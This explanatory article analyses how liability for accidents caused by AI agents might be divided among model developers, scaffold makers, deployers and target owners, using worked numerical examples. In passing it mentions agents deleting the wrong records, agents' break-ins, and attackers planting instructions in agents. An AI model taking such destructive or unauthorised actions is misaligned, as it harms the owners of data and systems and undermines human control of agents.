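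- **The RISE Act**, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from most claims when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use AI to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish information about their systems' design and limits. The professional would then bear much of what the developer might otherwise have owed.

The AI LEAD Act would also settle whether software counts as a product, which American courts have decided inconsistently. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI after her son's suicide, but other courts have limited such claims to physical goods.

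None of these proposals appears to have become law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse unless a member reintroduces it.

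## How each rule changes spending on safety

The rules for dividing fault apply after an accident, but they also affect how much each company spends on preventing accidents, because companies can anticipate them. Bessent's claim that liability is the best guarantee of safety depends on this effect.

Economists have used the same basic model for half a century to study how liability rules change spending on safety. *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort* traces the model to a 1973 article by John Brown. Each party, i, spends xᵢ on care, and the more the parties spend, the lower the chance of harm, p. If harm occurs, it costs the victim L. The best outcome has the lowest total cost, which is everyone's spending on care plus the expected loss, p × L, so a precaution is wasteful if it costs more than the expected loss it prevents.

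### Two firms that can each prevent part of the loss

Suppose a model developer can spend $12,000 on testing for destructive mistakes, and a scaffold maker can spend $12,000 on an approval step. An accident would cost a stranger $100,000. These figures are invented.

| Who takes care | Chance of an accident | Spending on care | Expected loss | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither firm | 50% | 0 | 50 | 50 |
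| One firm | 30% | 12 | 30 | 42 |
| Both firms | 10% | 24 | 10 | 34 |

The best outcome is for both firms to spend. Suppose they are strictly liable and always split the loss equally. If neither spends, each expects to pay 25. A firm that spent 12 would cut the expected loss from 50 to 30, but its own half would fall only from 25 to 15. It would spend 12 to save 10. The saving is also 10 if the other firm is already careful, so neither firm spends, and the total cost is 50.

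Bengt Holmström explained the general problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). When people share a joint result in fixed fractions, each bears the full burden of their own effort but receives only part of the benefit. A firm that bears a share sᵢ of the loss stops spending on care when another dollar would lower its share of the expected loss, sᵢ × p × L, by less than a dollar. For the best outcome, it should keep spending until another dollar would lower the whole expected loss, p × L, by less than a dollar. Only a firm that bears the entire loss has the right incentive, and because the shares add up to 100%, the other firm then has none.

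One solution is to make each firm pay the full 100. Both would then spend on safety, but together they would pay twice the victim's loss, so someone else would have to receive the extra money. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, describe a similar rule under which each polluter pays for all the damage it added. Punitive damages and civil penalties, such as those California is seeking from OpenAI, can also raise the total above the victim's loss, although courts don't set them by this formula.

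Negligence is another solution, because a firm that takes the required care owes nothing. Landes and Posner's *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (1980) and Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987) showed that a correctly set standard can produce enough care no matter how the court splits the loss among careless parties.

In the example, if only the scaffold maker is careless, it bears all the fault and expects to pay 30. If both firms are careless, each expects to pay 25. Spending 12 on safety is cheaper in either case, so both firms spend, and the total cost is 34. The victim bears the remaining expected loss of 10, since nobody was negligent.

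A lopsided split gives the same result. If juries put 90% of the fault on the developer whenever both firms are careless, the scaffold maker would expect to pay only 5 and might skip the approval step. But the developer would expect to pay 45, so it would spend the 12. The scaffold maker would then be the only careless firm and expect to pay 30, so it would pay for the approval step too. The mock jurors' disagreement over percentages may therefore do little harm to incentives, as long as real juries correctly decide which firms were careless.

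This result fails when the jury assigns a share of the fault to someone who will never pay, such as the attacker behind a planted instruction. Suppose every accident in the example is an attack, the attacker gets 70% of the fault, and liability is several. If only one firm is careless, it expects to pay 9 instead of 30, and if both are careless, each expects to pay 7.5. Neither therefore spends 12 on safety, and the total cost returns to 50. Section 14 of the Restatement would restore the incentive by making careless firms answer for the attacker's share. This incentive seems a stronger argument for the section than sympathy for the victim, because it would also reduce the number of victims.

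### When one firm has little to lose

Suppose the scaffold maker has assets of only 30, so it can lose no more than that. If it skips the approval step while the developer is careful, there is a 30% chance of an accident, and its expected payment is 9. It therefore stops spending on the approval step. The developer still takes care, and the total cost is 42.

Joint and several liability does not change this, because a careful developer is not liable. The exception for generative AI that Nguyen and colleagues propose would give neither firm in this example a reason to spend more. They argue that it would give companies of every size more reason to invest in safety and insurance, and that this would justify slower deployment.

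The result changes if reasonable care requires the developer to check who builds on its model. Suppose a check costs 3 and would lead the developer to refuse access until the scaffold maker added the approval step. If the developer skipped the check, a jury might put only 5% of the fault on it. Under several liability, it would expect to pay 1.5, so it would not check. Under joint liability, it would also cover the 70 that the scaffold maker could not pay, an expected cost of 21. So it would check, the scaffold maker would add the approval step, and the total cost would be 37.

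*The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety* draws the same distinction for construction. Joint liability suits a main contractor that can supervise its subcontractors, while proportionate liability suits parties that work independently. A developer that sells access to its model is somewhat like the main contractor, because it can set conditions and close accounts. A developer that lets anyone download its model cannot do this as easily. The volunteers behind an open-source scaffold have the same difficulty, and they have too little money at stake for any division of fault to influence them much. A duty to check is better placed on a company that builds a product from their code.

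Joint liability can also make a medium-sized firm less careful, as Kornhauser and Revesz showed in 1990. Suppose two firms are strictly liable, one with no money and the other with 55. There is a 50% chance of a loss of 100, and the second firm can spend 8 on an undo feature that would reduce the loss to 60. Under several liability, it would owe half the loss, so the feature would reduce its bill from 50 to 30. That would save it 10 on average, so it would buy the feature. Under joint liability, it would owe the full 100 or 60, and either bill would take everything it has, so the feature would save it nothing and it wouldn't buy it.

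A firm with assets above 100 would have a stronger incentive under joint liability, because the feature would save it 20 instead of 10. Kornhauser and Revesz conclude that neither rule is better at every level of wealth, and that this is also true under negligence. An exception for generative AI might therefore make a large developer more careful and a small deployer less careful.

A large enough catastrophe would cause more damage than any developer could pay for. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that in such cases negligence gives better incentives than strict liability. Under strict liability, a developer that would go bankrupt either way gains nothing by making the catastrophe smaller. Under negligence, a jury might clear the developer because it took extra care, and the company's lawyers can use that prospect to argue for more testing.

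In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets can choose among three safety programmes to reduce the chance of a $200 billion catastrophe. The last two columns below follow from those figures.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus expected harm | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
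| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme. If courts treated the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would pay $50 million for it and owe nothing after a catastrophe, which is less than $60 million.

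Ramakrishnan also expects negligence to encourage the comprehensive programme, but the figures do not support this. If courts required that programme, the developer would do better to keep the basic one and risk bankruptcy. So a negligence standard can make a developer spend more on safety than strict liability can, but it may have no effect if meeting it costs far more than the developer stands to lose.

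### When courts misjudge care

The argument for negligence assumes that courts judge care correctly. Suppose they misjudge one firm 25% of the time, clearing it when it was careless or blaming it when it was careful. If the other firm is careful and the court knows it, carelessness costs the first firm 22.5 on average. Care costs it 14.5, which is 12 for the care itself plus an expected 2.5 for being wrongly blamed. Care remains cheaper until the court's error rate reaches about 45%.

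Smaller errors can instead lead firms to waste money. The careful firm would pay up to 2.5 for records that proved its care in court but prevented no accidents. Craswell and Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that a slightly uncertain standard can lead firms to take too much care, while a very uncertain one can lead them to take too little. Small deployers probably face the most uncertainty, because they have few lawyers and no settled custom to follow. A published list of commands that should always need approval might help them more than any change in how courts divide fault.

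Some kinds of care are also hard for a court to verify. A court can see whether the software has an approval step, but it will have more trouble telling whether a developer trained its model carefully. If courts never found the developer negligent, it would spend nothing on safety, and the total cost in the example would be 42.

A mixed rule could fix this by making the scaffold maker liable only for negligence and the developer strictly liable for whatever loss remained. The scaffold maker would add the approval step as long as being careless meant paying at least half the loss. The developer would then bear the whole remaining loss, so it would spend 12 to reduce its expected payment from 30 to 10. Strict liability works here because the court does not need to know how the developer trained the model.

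### Why a developer might prefer not to know

A developer's choices about what to test and record also affect what evidence a court can see. Ramakrishnan points out that a company may find evidence, when testing its product, that it can cause a particular kind of harm. A plaintiff can use that evidence to prove causation and to show that the company knew of the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. Fear of bad publicity already discourages companies from looking for such evidence, and fear of lawsuits discourages them further. Regulators push the makers of drugs, chemicals and cars to test and report anyway, but American AI developers face much less of this pressure.

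In the venue example, the developer's 20% share of fault depended on the fact that it had seen the over-deletion in its own tests. A developer that had run no tests could claim ignorance. A jury could fault it for not testing, but the plaintiff would have to show what the tests would have found.

The rule on causation can even reward a riskier way of releasing a model. Criminals' use of a model through the developer's own service may appear in the developer's logs, but if the developer publishes the model for download, criminals can run it privately and the victim may never prove which model they used. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability makes this problem worse. Under negligence, the developer at least has to consider that a jury might find the riskier release careless.

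This argument is persuasive, but companies do not always follow the incentive. Anthropic and OpenAI published long reports on their agents' break-ins, which gave future plaintiffs much of the evidence they would need. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is not enough, and that government bodies or neutral experts should check whether developers are investigating the risks properly.

### How widely companies use agents

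Even careful firms cause more accidents if they do more of a risky activity. *Sharing Residual Liability* gives the example of driving, where someone who drives 10,000 miles a year is about ten times as likely to have an accident as someone who drives 1,000.

In the two-firm example, an expected loss of 10 remains when both firms are careful. Suppose serving each customer creates this expected loss, and a deployer can earn a profit of 6 by taking one more customer. Under negligence, a careful deployer takes the customer because strangers bear the loss. If it were strictly liable for the whole loss, it would turn the customer away, which is the better result since the loss exceeds the profit. But if the agent's work also brought benefits of 7 to people who do not pay for it, the total benefit of 13 would exceed the loss, and turning the customer away would be a mistake. Ramakrishnan opposes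 general strict liability for AI developers largely because of such benefits.

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who warned that current law might leave nobody liable for an agent's acts, favours strict liability for advanced AI. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that courts deciding negligence examine only precautions, so they cannot find a developer negligent for choosing to release a dangerous model. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can find the release itself negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for example, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court accepted that a company breaches its duty if it knowingly sells a drug too harmful for anyone to use.

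That reply works well for a single large decision, such as releasing a model, but less well for many small ones. A court is unlikely to ask whether a deployer should have stopped at its five-thousandth customer. So Weil's concern about the volume of use still seems sound for deployers.

Makers of open-source scaffolds earn nothing from each copy and cannot control how many people use their code. Strict liability might therefore lead them to stop publishing altogether rather than publish a little less.

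### When the target owner can take care too

In the next example, the owner of the target takes the scaffold maker's place and can spend 12 on backups and better logins. The chances of an accident stay the same.

| Rule | Developer spends? | Target owner spends? | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability, with no reduction for the owner's fault | Yes | No | 42 |
| Strict liability, with a careless owner bearing 25% | Yes | No | 42 |
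| Strict liability, with a careless owner bearing 50% | Yes | Yes | 34 |
| Negligence, whether contributory or comparative | Yes | Yes | 34 |

Under strict liability, an owner who expects full compensation has no financial reason to keep backups. Cutting a careless owner's compensation by 25% is not enough to change this, because the owner would lose 7.5 by being careless but spend 12 on being careful. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing, so the owner bears the remaining loss regardless of the share assigned to careless owners. The owner will therefore spend 12 to reduce that loss from 30 to 10.

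When courts measure care accurately, contributory and comparative negligence lead people to take the same care. Cooter and Ulen argued in *An Economic Case for Comparative Negligence* (1986) that comparative negligence gives better incentives when courts measure care imprecisely, because a small error then has a small effect. This matters for target owners, since almost any company has some small lapse in its security.

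Suppose courts would find 70% of reasonably careful owners partly at fault. Under contributory negligence, a careless developer would expect to pay 9 instead of 30, so it would stop spending on safety. Under comparative negligence, if courts assigned each of those owners 20% of the fault, the developer would still expect to pay about 26 and would take care.

Daniel Rubinfeld added another argument for dividing the loss in *The Efficiency of Comparative Negligence* (1987). Care costs some people more than others, but courts usually hold everyone to one standard. Dividing the loss lets the payment reflect how far each side fell short of that standard. A small gym that cannot afford a security team could then lose part of its claim instead of all of it. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, in *The Uneasy Case for Comparative Negligence* (2003), disputed that comparative negligence gives better incentives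 in general.

### How settlements change the incentive

Many claims settle, and the settlements may not match the shares of fault. Kornhauser and Revesz consider a $100 claim against two defendants, with a 50% chance of winning against each. Under several liability, the claim is worth $50 if the defendants are equally at fault. Under joint liability, it is worth $75 if the outcomes are independent, because the victim can collect the full $100 by beating either defendant. Kornhauser (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability*, notes that lawyers had largely overlooked this difference, which affects both how much care defendants take and their risk of insolvency.

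Joint liability therefore puts more pressure on defendants as a group, but it weakens the connection between a company's own fault and what it pays. If one defendant is 25% at fault and the other 75%, they expect to pay $12.50 and $37.50 under several liability, and about $31 and $44 under joint liability with independent outcomes. So a company that improved enough to move from the larger share to the smaller one would save $25 under several liability but only $12.50 under joint liability.

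In the settlement model that Kornhauser and Revesz use, what a defendant pays can be unrelated to its share of fault. They assume that a settlement reduces the remaining claim only by the amount paid, as in California, and that courts do not closely review the settlement's size. If a trial would cost each defendant $10, both settle for $40 regardless of their shares. California's good-faith test should limit this effect, because it compares a settlement with the company's likely share.

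Joint liability also affects whether a case settles. It discourages settlement when the outcomes for the two defendants are independent, as they might be if the dispute is about how careful each company was. It tends to encourage settlement when both defendants will win or lose together, as they might if the case depends on the economic loss rule.

### What happened when states limited joint liability

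Most American states have limited joint liability, many of them in the 1980s, so researchers can compare what happened before and after. In *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (2012), Carvell, Currie and MacLeod found that the reforms accompanied a fall in the accidental death rate. One would expect a rise if joint liability generally made people more careful.

In their theory, the effect of joint liability depends on whether courts can observe how much care each party took and on how the parties' actions combine to cause harm. One likely explanation is that a victim who can collect everything from a rich defendant has little reason to pursue a poorer one. After a reform removes that option, the victim has to pursue both, so the poorer defendant has more to fear.

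Medical studies support the same conclusion. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* describes a study by Toshiaki Iizuka that used American hospital records from 1994 to 2007. Limiting joint liability reduced preventable complications, apparently because it made doctors more accountable, but capping punitive damages increased them. An earlier study by Currie and MacLeod, which used American birth records from 1989 to 2001, also found fewer complications after joint liability reforms.

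This evidence gives only limited guidance about AI agents. States did not choose their rules at random, and they often changed several at once, so something else could explain part of the improvement. Many accidental deaths involve only one careless party, or none. A hospital and a doctor are usually insured and work together closely, unlike a model developer and a three-person deployer. All these studies concern injury and death, while most accidents involving AI agents so far have caused financial loss.

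Still, the results are a good reason to doubt that joint liability would automatically make agents safer. It may instead lead the smaller companies in the supply chain to spend less on safety.

### Placing the whole loss on one party

Courts could avoid dividing fault by percentage by placing the whole loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). In the PocketOS case, that party was probably Railway, which only had to extend its existing deletion delay.

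The idea lowers the total cost in the two-firm example. If the developer is strictly liable for the whole loss, it spends 12 to reduce its expected payment from 50 to 30. The total cost is then 42, compared with 50 under the equal split. The developer could also pay the scaffold maker 12 to add the approval step, which would reduce the developer's expected payment by another 20 and bring the total cost down to 34.

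If the firms cannot make such a deal, the scaffold maker does nothing. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, warn that a party that faces no liability will spend too little on prevention. Courts may also struggle to identify the cheapest avoider. A target owner may be best placed to prevent data loss but unable to stop an agent from sending a fraudulent payment, so no single party is the right choice for every accident.

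### Dividing the loss by Shapley value

Another method measures how much each party added to the risk. Suppose the developer's lapse alone would add 10 to the expected loss, the scaffold maker's alone would add 30, and both together would add 60. If the developer's lapse comes first, it adds 10 and the scaffold maker's adds 50. If the scaffold maker's comes first, each adds 30. Each party's Shapley value is the average of what its lapse adds in the two orders, which is 20 for the developer and 40 for the scaffold maker. Ferey and Dehez applied this method to tort cases in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016).

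This rule could produce good incentives without a standard of care. In the original two-firm example, each lapse adds 20 to the expected loss, whichever lapse is counted first. If each careless firm had to pay 20 on average, each would spend 12 on safety instead, and the total cost would be 34. Unlike under Holmström's fixed split, a firm that takes care would not pay a share of the loss.

This rule is difficult to apply because a court would have to estimate the chance of an accident for every combination of careless and careful parties, which means 32 combinations for five parties. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) offers a faster way to compute such values when losses spread through a network. But the court would still have to estimate the underlying probabilities, such as how likely an agent was to delete the wrong records.

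The Shapley value also doesn't account for what each party knew. In the venue example, the loss required all four lapses, so each party would bear 25% of it. The venue would recover $750,000 instead of $850,000, and the developer that hid its test results would bear the same share as the venue that skipped a backup. With no added liability for concealment, a developer would probably have less reason to be open with its customers.

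### Insurance

Insurance could restore the incentive to spend on safety that a small firm loses when it can't pay full damages. Suppose the scaffold maker with assets of 30 had to carry 100 of liability cover. An insurer that could check the firm's software would charge about 30 if the approval step was missing and almost nothing if it was there, because a careful firm owes nothing. The scaffold maker would then spend the 12 on the approval step.

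The scaffold maker would not buy this cover voluntarily, since being careless without insurance costs it only 9. The law, or a developer that controls access to the model, would have to require the cover. The insurer must also be able to check whether each scaffold maker uses the approval step. If it charged them all the same price, each would save 12 by skipping that step.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that the availability and scope of insurance will help show how much AI liability is reasonable. This seems right for small deployers, because a rule requiring insurance would amount to a ban if no insurer would cover them at an affordable price. Insurers prefer losses that happen independently, but one flaw in a popular model could affect thousands of policyholders at once. The setup error at Irregular, which reached four AI developers, was a small example.

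### Contracts that repair or undo the rule

Contracts between suppliers can improve on a poor rule. Under the equal split in the two-firm example, each firm bears 25 if neither takes care, but only 17 if both do. Both would gain by agreeing to spend the 12 each, provided each could check that the other had done so.

Real bargaining may fall short of this. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses a market in which one company supplies a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Extra safety work by the supplier benefits all the agencies, but each agency negotiates its fee separately, and the supplier receives only part of the benefit. The supplier may therefore spend too little, even when the agencies as a group would pay for more. The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's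 profits, because they compete with each other.

In the main version of Tsoy's analysis, the agencies bear all the costs of accidents. Making the supplier liable gives similar results, probably because it can pass the cost on through its fees. So how the law splits liability between a developer and a deployer may matter less for safety than how they bargain. The analysis covers ordinary mistakes rather than catastrophes, and it assumes the companies can pay.

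Putting all the pressure on deployers might even reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyses a developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's model. It finds that weak safety requirements on the specialist alone can make the final product less safe, while suitable requirements on both can make it safer. Tsoy models competition and bargaining differently and does not find the harmful effect, so it may depend on the details of the market.

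A contract with the victim is more likely to undo the rule. Liability caps like those PocketOS probably faced could reduce a supplier's expected payment to almost nothing. In the example, with a cap of 6, a careless scaffold maker would expect to pay 1.8, less than the 12 it would cost to take care. Customers who understood the risk could demand a higher cap or a lower price, but few can tell how often an agent will delete the wrong thing.

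A contractual cap on liability does not bind people outside the contract. But if the economic loss rule blocks their claims, the supplier's expected payment to them is zero, and changing the percentages of fault will not lead it to spend more on safety.
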